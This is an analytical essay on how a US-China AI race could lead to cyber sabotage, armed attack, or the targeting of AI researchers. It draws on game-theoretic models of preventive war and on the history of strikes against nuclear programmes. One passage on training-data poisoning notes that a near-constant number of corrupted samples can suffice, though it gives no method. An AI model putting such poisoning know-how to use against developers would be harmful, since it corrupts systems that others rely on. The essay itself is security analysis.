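# Cyber attacks and conflict arising from an AI race, including the targeting of key individuals

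## The AI race and what rivals could attack

The AI race is the competition, above all between the United States and China, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is ordinary business, in which companies hire researchers, buy chips and release products. People who study war follow it because some officials and writers think the winner would gain much more than a market. If the winner could dominate every other country, a government that expected to lose might try to stop its rival by stealing its work, sabotaging it, launching missiles or drones, or attacking the people who build the systems.

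Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains several, most of which describe a system that does valuable work at least as well as a person, over a general range of tasks and with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI might lead to superintelligence through what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can do AI research designs a better successor, which then designs a better one still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put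 the chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists.

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage drives the AI race. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. For example, AI that could locate all of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers might leave that enemy with no nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that any AI could reliably find them all, because the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and keep systems off the network, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual attack.

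### The rivals and what they say they want

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China has large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a group of start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China. Gul is writing about commerce, but the contrast also matters for attacks, because crippling one Chinese developer would leave many others at work.

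Officials in Washington openly describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and President Donald Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Some of this talk is about holding the other side back. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of actions that would "slow geopolitical rivals".

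China's declared aims are less clear. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, counts President Xi Jinping among the national leaders who intend to lead in AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that Americans mistake the ambitions in Beijing's central policy documents for achievements. Chinese officials also warn of AI's threats to security and governance, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). None of this amounts to a declared goal of reaching superintelligence first.

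### Whether both sides are racing

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, writes that the account of a China determined to reach superintelligence first and use it to secure lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues also doubt this account. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not see China talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues recall earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Even the American government has been inconsistent. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200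 chips to China under certain conditions.

This is a good case, but it relies heavily on the absence of public signs, and a secret programme would give few. There is also evidence against it. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown after several incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow. These events show intense competition for the best models, but neither they nor any other evidence so far has established that a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence exists.

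Whether a rival is actually racing may matter less than whether leaders believe it is. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the strategic facts rather than on the facts themselves. A government could attack because it wrongly believed its rival was racing. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

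### How capable AI is, and how close the two countries are

By late 2026 the strongest models can carry out long pieces of skilled work with little help. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI, in which models attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had just released, completed 17. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Progress is also quick. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, the best American model of December 2025 in one of its tables led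 the best Chinese one by fewer than ten points.

How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models in a test of front-end coding. In early October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026). By late November, the American lead looked larger. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of that difference came from a recent change in the index's method.

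Estimates in months of how far Chinese models trail American ones are steadier than rankings on any one leaderboard. Kimi K3, for example, fell from third place to ninth on one leaderboard between July and September. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the American institute, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. The true gap may be larger, because Epoch AI counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this reason, and Tom's Hardware reports that tighter chip rules and security could widen the gap to nine months. An American lead of six to nine months is a fair estimate from this evidence.

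The American lead would probably be longer if Chinese developers had only their own work to build on. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence behind the calculation is scarce.

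### Kinds of attack

Cyber espionage means breaking into computer systems to copy information. An intruder might copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Distillation, by contrast, can work through the ordinary paid service, without a break-in.

Cyber sabotage means breaking into computer systems to degrade, damage or destroy what they run. For example, an attacker could get into a data centre's controls and shut off its cooling. A company that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage, because both begin with the same kind of access.

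An armed attack uses physical force. For example, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes Iran's targeting of two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

### The five inputs

A rival could attack the five inputs that Frazier says set the pace of AI: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. These differ considerably in where they are located and how an attacker could reach them.

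AI developers need specialised chips, and a large share of the world's advanced chips is made in Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. The chips are housed in data centres, tens of thousands to a building, at fixed and publicly known addresses. An attacker could therefore target either the chip supply or the data centres. Governments can also restrict the supply without an attack. The United States uses export controls, and it has recently tightened the rules under which data centres elsewhere in Asia may rent capacity to Chinese customers. Reuters, as cited by Tom's Hardware, linked delays in Zhipu's releases to reduced access to chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei chips, which would make it less exposed to such measures.

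Data is more scattered. Qian points out that American and Chinese developers do their early training on much the same material, the mostly Western public internet; Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. Specialised data for later training increasingly sets models apart. The American industry that supplies it is well ahead, and Chinese labs still buy from it. An attacker could steal data or poison it by planting corrupted samples where a developer will collect them. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupted samples needed stayed nearly constant however large the training set was, so a larger set does not by itself protect a developer. Poisoning therefore takes little effort in principle, but it does not follow that an outsider could get the samples past a careful developer.

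Algorithms, the methods for building and training models, exist as code on company computers and in what employees know. Cybersecurity, trade secret law and employment law protect them. Rivals can steal algorithms through espionage, but much also leaks without spying, through blog posts, conversations and people changing jobs. Destroying an algorithm is much harder than copying it, because the people who wrote it can usually write it again.

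The fourth input, energy, depends on large, visible equipment. A site in Indiana that serves Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and one in Texas that serves OpenAI draws about 295. Hackers could attack the controls of power and cooling systems, and missiles or drones could hit power plants and transmission lines. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this helps it little at the frontier while it lacks the chips to use the power. By the same reasoning, an attack on electricity would do the most harm where chips are plentiful and power is scarce.

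People are the least protected input, at least in the United States. In July 2025, Frazier found legal and physical safeguards for the other four inputs but no clear strategy for protecting people. One precedent for the danger is scientist targeting, which means capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to hold back a rival's weapons programme. Unlike weapons scientists, most AI researchers work for private companies, on products with civilian as well as military uses. They are also few and unevenly spread. About 200 researchers led the work that made DeepSeek famous. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, but many then build careers in America. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Frazier infers from the size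 of such teams, and from the sums companies pay to hire leading researchers, that losing a handful could delay a country's progress. The inference is plausible, but high pay reflects what an employer hopes to gain and is weak evidence of how long a programme would take to recover from a loss.

### Motives for attack and ways to deter it

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, a state might bomb a half-built data centre for fear of what its owner could do with the AI in three years' time. A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes that a rival is about to strike, for example by bombing an airfield where enemy aircraft stand armed and fuelled. Fear of losing an AI race is mainly a motive for prevention. It could become a motive for pre-emption if a government believed that its rival's AI was close to neutralising its nuclear forces.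 Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that such a government might feel an "imperative to strike first".

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm in response, as when a nuclear power promises to retaliate for a strike on its cities. Deterrence by denial works by making the act unlikely to succeed. A developer can practise it by hardening its data centres, or by keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere that losing one would hardly slow it. Unlike denial, punishment requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Mueller observes that a large missile strike would be obvious, whereas a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay covert, and a state that expects to remain unidentified has little reason to fear retaliation. The same problem affects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal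 that rivals deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it.

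## Why a race can make attacking first look rational

### The commitment problem

War wastes lives, money and equipment, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer a deal that brings the same result without the fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2 in the fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 5 − 2 = 3 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 3. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

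One of his answers is that each side has private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it has reason to bluff, so the two may disagree about who would win. AI could widen that disagreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

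Another of his answers, the commitment problem, matters more for an AI race. A state that will be much stronger tomorrow cannot bind itself today not to use that strength. Even if it sincerely promises to respect the present division, it can demand more once it is stronger, and no world court or police force could hold it to its word. The weaker state can see this coming, and may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can turn bargaining into war even when both sides know everything about each other.

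### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Two states compete for a prize worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit today, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One state is in decline. If it fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole stream. If it fights next year, after its rival has built far better AI, its chance is 0.1. War reduces its payoff by *c* in either year. It can also yield at any time and get 0.

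Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − *c*, or 5 − *c*. If the declining state waits, the best it can hope for this year is that its rival lets it have the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rival will concede no more than it has to, which is what the declining state could get by fighting: 0.1 × 10 − *c*, or 1 − *c*. If that is negative, the declining state will yield and get 0. So:

- Fighting now pays 5 − *c*.
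- Waiting pays at most 1, plus 0.9 times the larger of 0 and 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 2, for example, the declining state gets 3 by fighting and at most 1 by waiting. It attacks whenever *c* is below 4. Its rival would promise it a fair share of every future prize to avoid the war, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise. The rival can hand over only this year's prize before the balance shifts, which is too little to prevent the attack.

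Suppose that the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.45. Fighting next year would then be worth 4.5 − *c*, and waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − *c*), or 5.05 − 0.9*c*. That is more than the 5 − *c* from fighting now, for any *c*. (If *c* is above 4.5, the state would yield next year, but waiting still brings it up to 1, while fighting now brings less than 0.5.) One year's concession can make up for a small decline. The danger comes from a shift too large and fast for the rising state to compensate its rival in advance.

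A real government would not know whether its rival was about to make such a leap in AI. Suppose the declining state expects that, without the leap, the odds of winning next year will still be even. If it thinks the leap is 50% likely, it attacks only if *c* is below about 3.2. At 20%, the limit is about 1.4, and at 10% it does not attack whatever the value of *c*. A change in leaders' beliefs about the leap can therefore start or prevent a war, even if the rival's actual progress in AI stays the same.

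Nuclear weapons make attacking first less attractive in two ways. First, they raise *c*. A state that attacks a nuclear power risks losing its own cities, which would make *c* far greater than 4 and probably greater than the entire prize. Second, they make waiting better for a declining state, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to give up everything. If its weapons guaranteed it half the prize for good, yielding next year would be worth 5 instead of 0. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and attacking would never be the better choice.

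Covert sabotage looks likely to bring much smaller losses than a war like that. Suppose the loss from war would be 20, too high for an open attack to make sense, and an act of sabotage has an even chance of delaying the shift by a year, during which the declining state keeps the prize. The sabotage is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. That gain is small, but a saboteur who stays unidentified may lose almost nothing. However, the sabotage could be discovered and lead to war. If the chance of this were more than about 2%, the expected loss from war would exceed the gain. A government that underestimated that chance could start a war it would never have chosen.

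### What makes an attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes them, the pressure to attack depends on four variables:

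- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be;
- what those would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the possibility that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

In the worked example, the shift is the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the effectiveness of an attack is the 0.5 chance of winning now, and the cost is *c*. For the fourth variable, expected abuse, the example makes the bleak assumption that the rival will demand all it can get next year. Two countries that expected no abuse would have little reason to fight, even with a large shift between them.

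Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, but leaving them uninformed isn't safe either.

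There is a little evidence from exercises that beliefs have this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This result is consistent with what Burdette and Demelash expect, although an aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise do not bear the consequences of what they recommend.

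From three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks. One explanation, suggested by their variables, is that a state without AGI would be risking war based on a forecast, whereas a state that already had it would know what the technology could do and might have new weapons that made an attack easier. If the present American lead held, the United States would be the country with a monopoly to protect.

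### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest consider the position of a country that expects the United States to win the AI race. They call the worst outcome it might fear "trampling", meaning that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the country's survival. A government that expected this might accept even a risk of nuclear war.

In the worked example, the declining state gets 0 if it yields, so it loses only the prize. Suppose instead that it fears being trampled, which counts as −20, and that this would happen if it yielded next year or lost a war at any time. It would then attack whenever *c* is below 12, rather than below 4. A country that expects to be destroyed if it waits will accept a much more damaging war to avoid waiting.

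An adversary would have to believe several things first, however. Patell and Guest point out that it may not be certain that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would want to use it for trampling. If a government gave each of these a 50% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. In the original version of the example, that is too low for an attack to be worthwhile at any cost. An adversary might also expect to catch up eventually, and so need reassurance for only a few years.

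Patell and Guest defend a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States convinces its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could. They argue that this serves American interests because a war against a near-equal would severely harm even the winner. They note that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

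Making such a commitment believable is hard for two reasons. The first, the power shift problem, is a form of the commitment problem. How a country behaves while others can still resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. A penalty that seems heavy now might also look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Governments change hands, so even a rival that fully trusted the current president would have to worry about the next one. Leaders also change their minds, and no official has ever had the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring.

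A public promise does little to solve either problem. Promises are usually somewhat credible because voters and other countries punish leaders who break them. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary when the country seemed to gain from it. Other countries punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate in future, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. In principle, it would be better to make trampling difficult or impossible in advance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Some of the mechanisms they consider depend on technology that does not exist yet.

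It might not reassure China that private companies, rather than the government, are building American AI. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing could therefore see a company that thinks it is only competing for customers as part of a national effort.

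### Whether the danger is a reason not to race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if racing invites attack, a government might do better not to race. Rendall and colleagues draw on the paper when they discuss preventive war. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If so, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to use force before the project was finished. The race would also push both countries to loosen their safety precautions, and victory could put unchecked power in the hands of a few people at home. If superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, there is much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions that make a race seem necessary also make it unwise, and that rivals should agree not to pursue superintelligence and check that the others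 comply.

Their conclusion depends heavily on whether anyone could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think verification is possible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. States have verified agreements under those conditions before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much less hopeful about AI in general. They find its civilian and military uses so closely integrated, and often so alike, that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Both views could be right if a superintelligence project were separate, secret and state-run. At present, the most capable systems come from companies that sell them to the public, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's description better.

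*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result with a mathematical model of the race to AGI. In the model, the winner takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe would fall on everyone. A country that holds back still faces the danger, because its rival may go ahead anyway, and it gives up any control over the outcome. Even a slim chance of controlling AGI is better than that, so the size of the risk has no effect on a country's decision. Raising the risk enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss once the risk is counted.

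The model concerns racing rather than attacking, but it also bears on attacks. If nothing about the danger will persuade the leader to slow down, a country that is behind has one fewer peaceful way to stop it. The leader's unwillingness to slow down follows from the assumption that coming second is worth almost nothing, and sharing the prize weakens the incentive to go first. Verification, Katzke and Futerman's remedy, slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out of the agreement and rush to finish, less stable.

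Winning the race may be worth less than either side thinks. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a belief in decisive advantage gives states an incentive for preventive war, but they question the belief. Even a country that had built an AGI and could control it might not be able to use AI safely for whatever it wanted. Someone might misuse the AGI, people might gradually lose control to AI, or a later, more powerful system might not share human aims. A rival that understood this would have less to fear from coming second, though it might find an AGI that nobody controlled just as frightening.

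### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect that neither the United States nor China would attack the other over AI. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that AI could not make these weapons useless. He doubts that it could reliably find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons, or provide a perfect defence against those that were left. A country that feared for its missiles could also turn to other ways of delivering warheads. In his view, even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI would help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or to turn societies against themselves.

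The attacker would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, because a few surviving warheads could destroy a few cities. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, and that many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once to achieve this. Some writers think AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

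A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers what would happen if AGI did threaten a country's ability to strike back. That country would take great risks to preserve it. Rendall and colleagues suggest, for example, that a weaker state that was losing ground might let a machine decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. They also object to Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and seems to treat this as a reason to discount the threat. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have imagined a virus before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real danger.

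This objection is a better reason to be less confident than to reject Fearon's main argument. He gives specific reasons why a disarming strike would fail, while the opposing case rests mostly on how little anyone knows about superintelligence. A 2026 paper from OpenAI describes the uncertainty about future AI as so deep that it allows for radically different and often incompatible pictures of international security. Fearon has the stronger argument for any AI that engineers can describe today, but neither side has much basis for its claims about a true superintelligence.

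Even if Fearon is right, a mistaken fear of a first strike could still start a war. His argument will reassure Beijing only if Beijing believes it, and few governments would stake their survival on an essay's predictions about what AI will never be able to do.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

In her contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the time before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. Before then, governments are unsure how capable their rivals are, what they intend and what would provoke them. Kreps builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another into arming itself too. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin,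 Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because there are no missile silos to photograph and much of the progress is in data, private code and computer clusters.

Kreps therefore argues that moving through this period quickly and openly would be safer than a long, secretive approach. A government might then use AGI to avoid blunders, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might backfire. Her argument assumes that the leading governments and companies can see roughly how far the others have got, from published tests or from how much computing power they use. She suggests that tracking chips, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' electricity use could provide some of this information without intrusive inspections. She concedes that a country that opened up while its rival kept secrets could be at a disadvantage.

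Kreps's remedy is aimed at wars that start from misunderstanding. It does less for the commitment problem and could make it worse. The declining state in the worked example attacks because it correctly foresees its decline. If it had put the chance of its rival's leap at 10%, it would have stayed at peace, so showing it proof that the leap was imminent could start the war. The speed of the decline also matters. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in a single year leads to war, but the same fall spread over eight years, at 0.05 a year, would never make an attack worthwhile, because a concession each year could make up for the next small loss.

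Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, objects to speed on other grounds, arguing that companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so even a faster race would leave time to adjust. But Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A more sudden change weakens the case for hurrying. Kreps's case for openness holds up better, as long as rivals see a gradual change and not proof that they are about to lose.

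### Whether leaders would act on the logic

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either risking nuclear war to stop the other from doing something that looks as harmless as training a computer program.

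Attacking first would also be hard in practice. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The essay also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country building an atomic bomb must first produce a certain amount of nuclear material, whereas AI improves from one model to the next, and a cautious leader can decide at each step to wait a little longer.

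China's leaders might also not believe in the threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American development closely and competently, helped by weak security at the American projects. But it also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. As long as that scepticism lasts, it lowers the risk of an attack. But if an American system did something that suddenly convinced them, China would have little time for diplomacy.

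Rendall and colleagues accept that their doubts are not conclusive. States have launched preventive wars to stop an unfavourable shift in power, and leaders have run terrible risks for the same reason. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles near its coast. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of such a war was "1 in 3 to even". Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar gamble to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

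According to an abstract republished in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, leaders who cannot tell how bad it would be to lose a race to AGI may feel strong pressure to prevent defeat, but they may also hesitate to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Most of the RAND work suggests that hesitation is more likely. According to RAND's summary of their article, Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues list preventive war among six ways AI could contribute to a major war, but think none of the six is likely to trigger one directly. Nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and leaders usually try to manage a crisis rather than escalate it.

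Those restraints apply mainly to open war. A leader who would never bomb a nuclear power's data centres might still approve a cyberattack that could pass for a technical fault. Sabotage can also fail or rest on bad intelligence, but a failed attempt harms the attacker much less than a failed war, and a government can try sabotage more than once.

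## Past attacks on rival weapons programmes

Since the Second World War, governments have bombed, sabotaged and hacked nuclear programmes to keep their rivals from getting nuclear weapons. These attacks are the closest precedent for how an attack on an AI project might go. In each case, a state feared a future shift in power and thought it could reach the sites where its rival was working towards it.

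### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tried to explain these decisions. (Kreps is the same Sarah Kreps who thinks a faster move to AGI might be safer.) They collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They included the second group because attacks were few and a list of attacks alone would leave out the governments that held back. They then tested statistically which conditions made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking.

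The likelihood rose if the two states had fought each other before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, a result that strong would occur by chance about once in 200 times. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same number. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't show that Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified the cases well.

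According to an earlier version of the work, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deters attackers. This finding is less alarming for the United States and China, because the countries in the data could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* shows that the expected consequences did affect some decisions. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because its officials expected international condemnation. In 2007, Israel asked the United States to bomb a Syrian reactor, but President George W. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed the reactor itself.

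The commitment problem also appears in the history of nuclear programmes. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared weapons programmes with armed conflict across many countries, and the data fitted their expectation that rivals have reason to use force before a programme is finished.

Most of the attacks took place during existing wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two in peacetime, Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria. They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes for the first time in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the following year. This sequence is what Fuhrmann and Kreps would have expected, though one case can't confirm their theory.

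### Seventy attacks since 1942

Doreen Horschig, who studies nuclear policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses a broader definition in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*. She counts covert or limited force against the people and materials of a nuclear weapons programme as well as its buildings, and includes programmes in countries that already have the bomb. She leaves out attacks that governments only considered. She finds 70 attacks between 1942 and 2023. *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig, 2024) reports that assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage, cyber weapons and, more recently, drones. Israel carried out many of the attacks, and eight other states carried out the rest.

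Attacks have become slightly more frequent. Horschig counts 15 in the early 2020s, more than in the whole of the 1980s. Seven of the 70 came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the most in any two-year period. But some recent entries are uncertain, including two Iranian scientists who fell ill and died in May 2022, and Russian hackers' attempts to breach three American nuclear laboratories, whose purpose is unknown outside Russia. Similarly unclear events in the 1950s may never have become public, so better reporting could explain part of the rise. Horschig sees no major expansion. She concludes that, leaving aside attacks attributed to Israel, most states do not seem to turn to force when diplomacy fails.

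The attackers have faced few diplomatic consequences. *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig's paper introducing the dataset, finds that other countries have mostly gone no further than verbal condemnation, and that they tend to keep quiet if the victim does. After the 2007 raid, for example, Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about it, and few foreign leaders criticised Israel. An AI developer that hid an act of sabotage to protect its reputation might get as little support.

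### Heavy water in Norway

German nuclear researchers in the Second World War wanted heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. Such a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies believed was the main chokepoint of the German programme.

The Allies needed several attempts to cut off the supply. In November 1942, British commandos set out for the plant in gliders, which crashed, and the Germans killed the survivors. Three months later, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got inside and blew up the equipment that produced the heavy water, but the Germans had it working again within months. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, which according to Fuhrmann set production back by another few months. Germany then tried to move its heavy water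 out of Norway, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing eighteen people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

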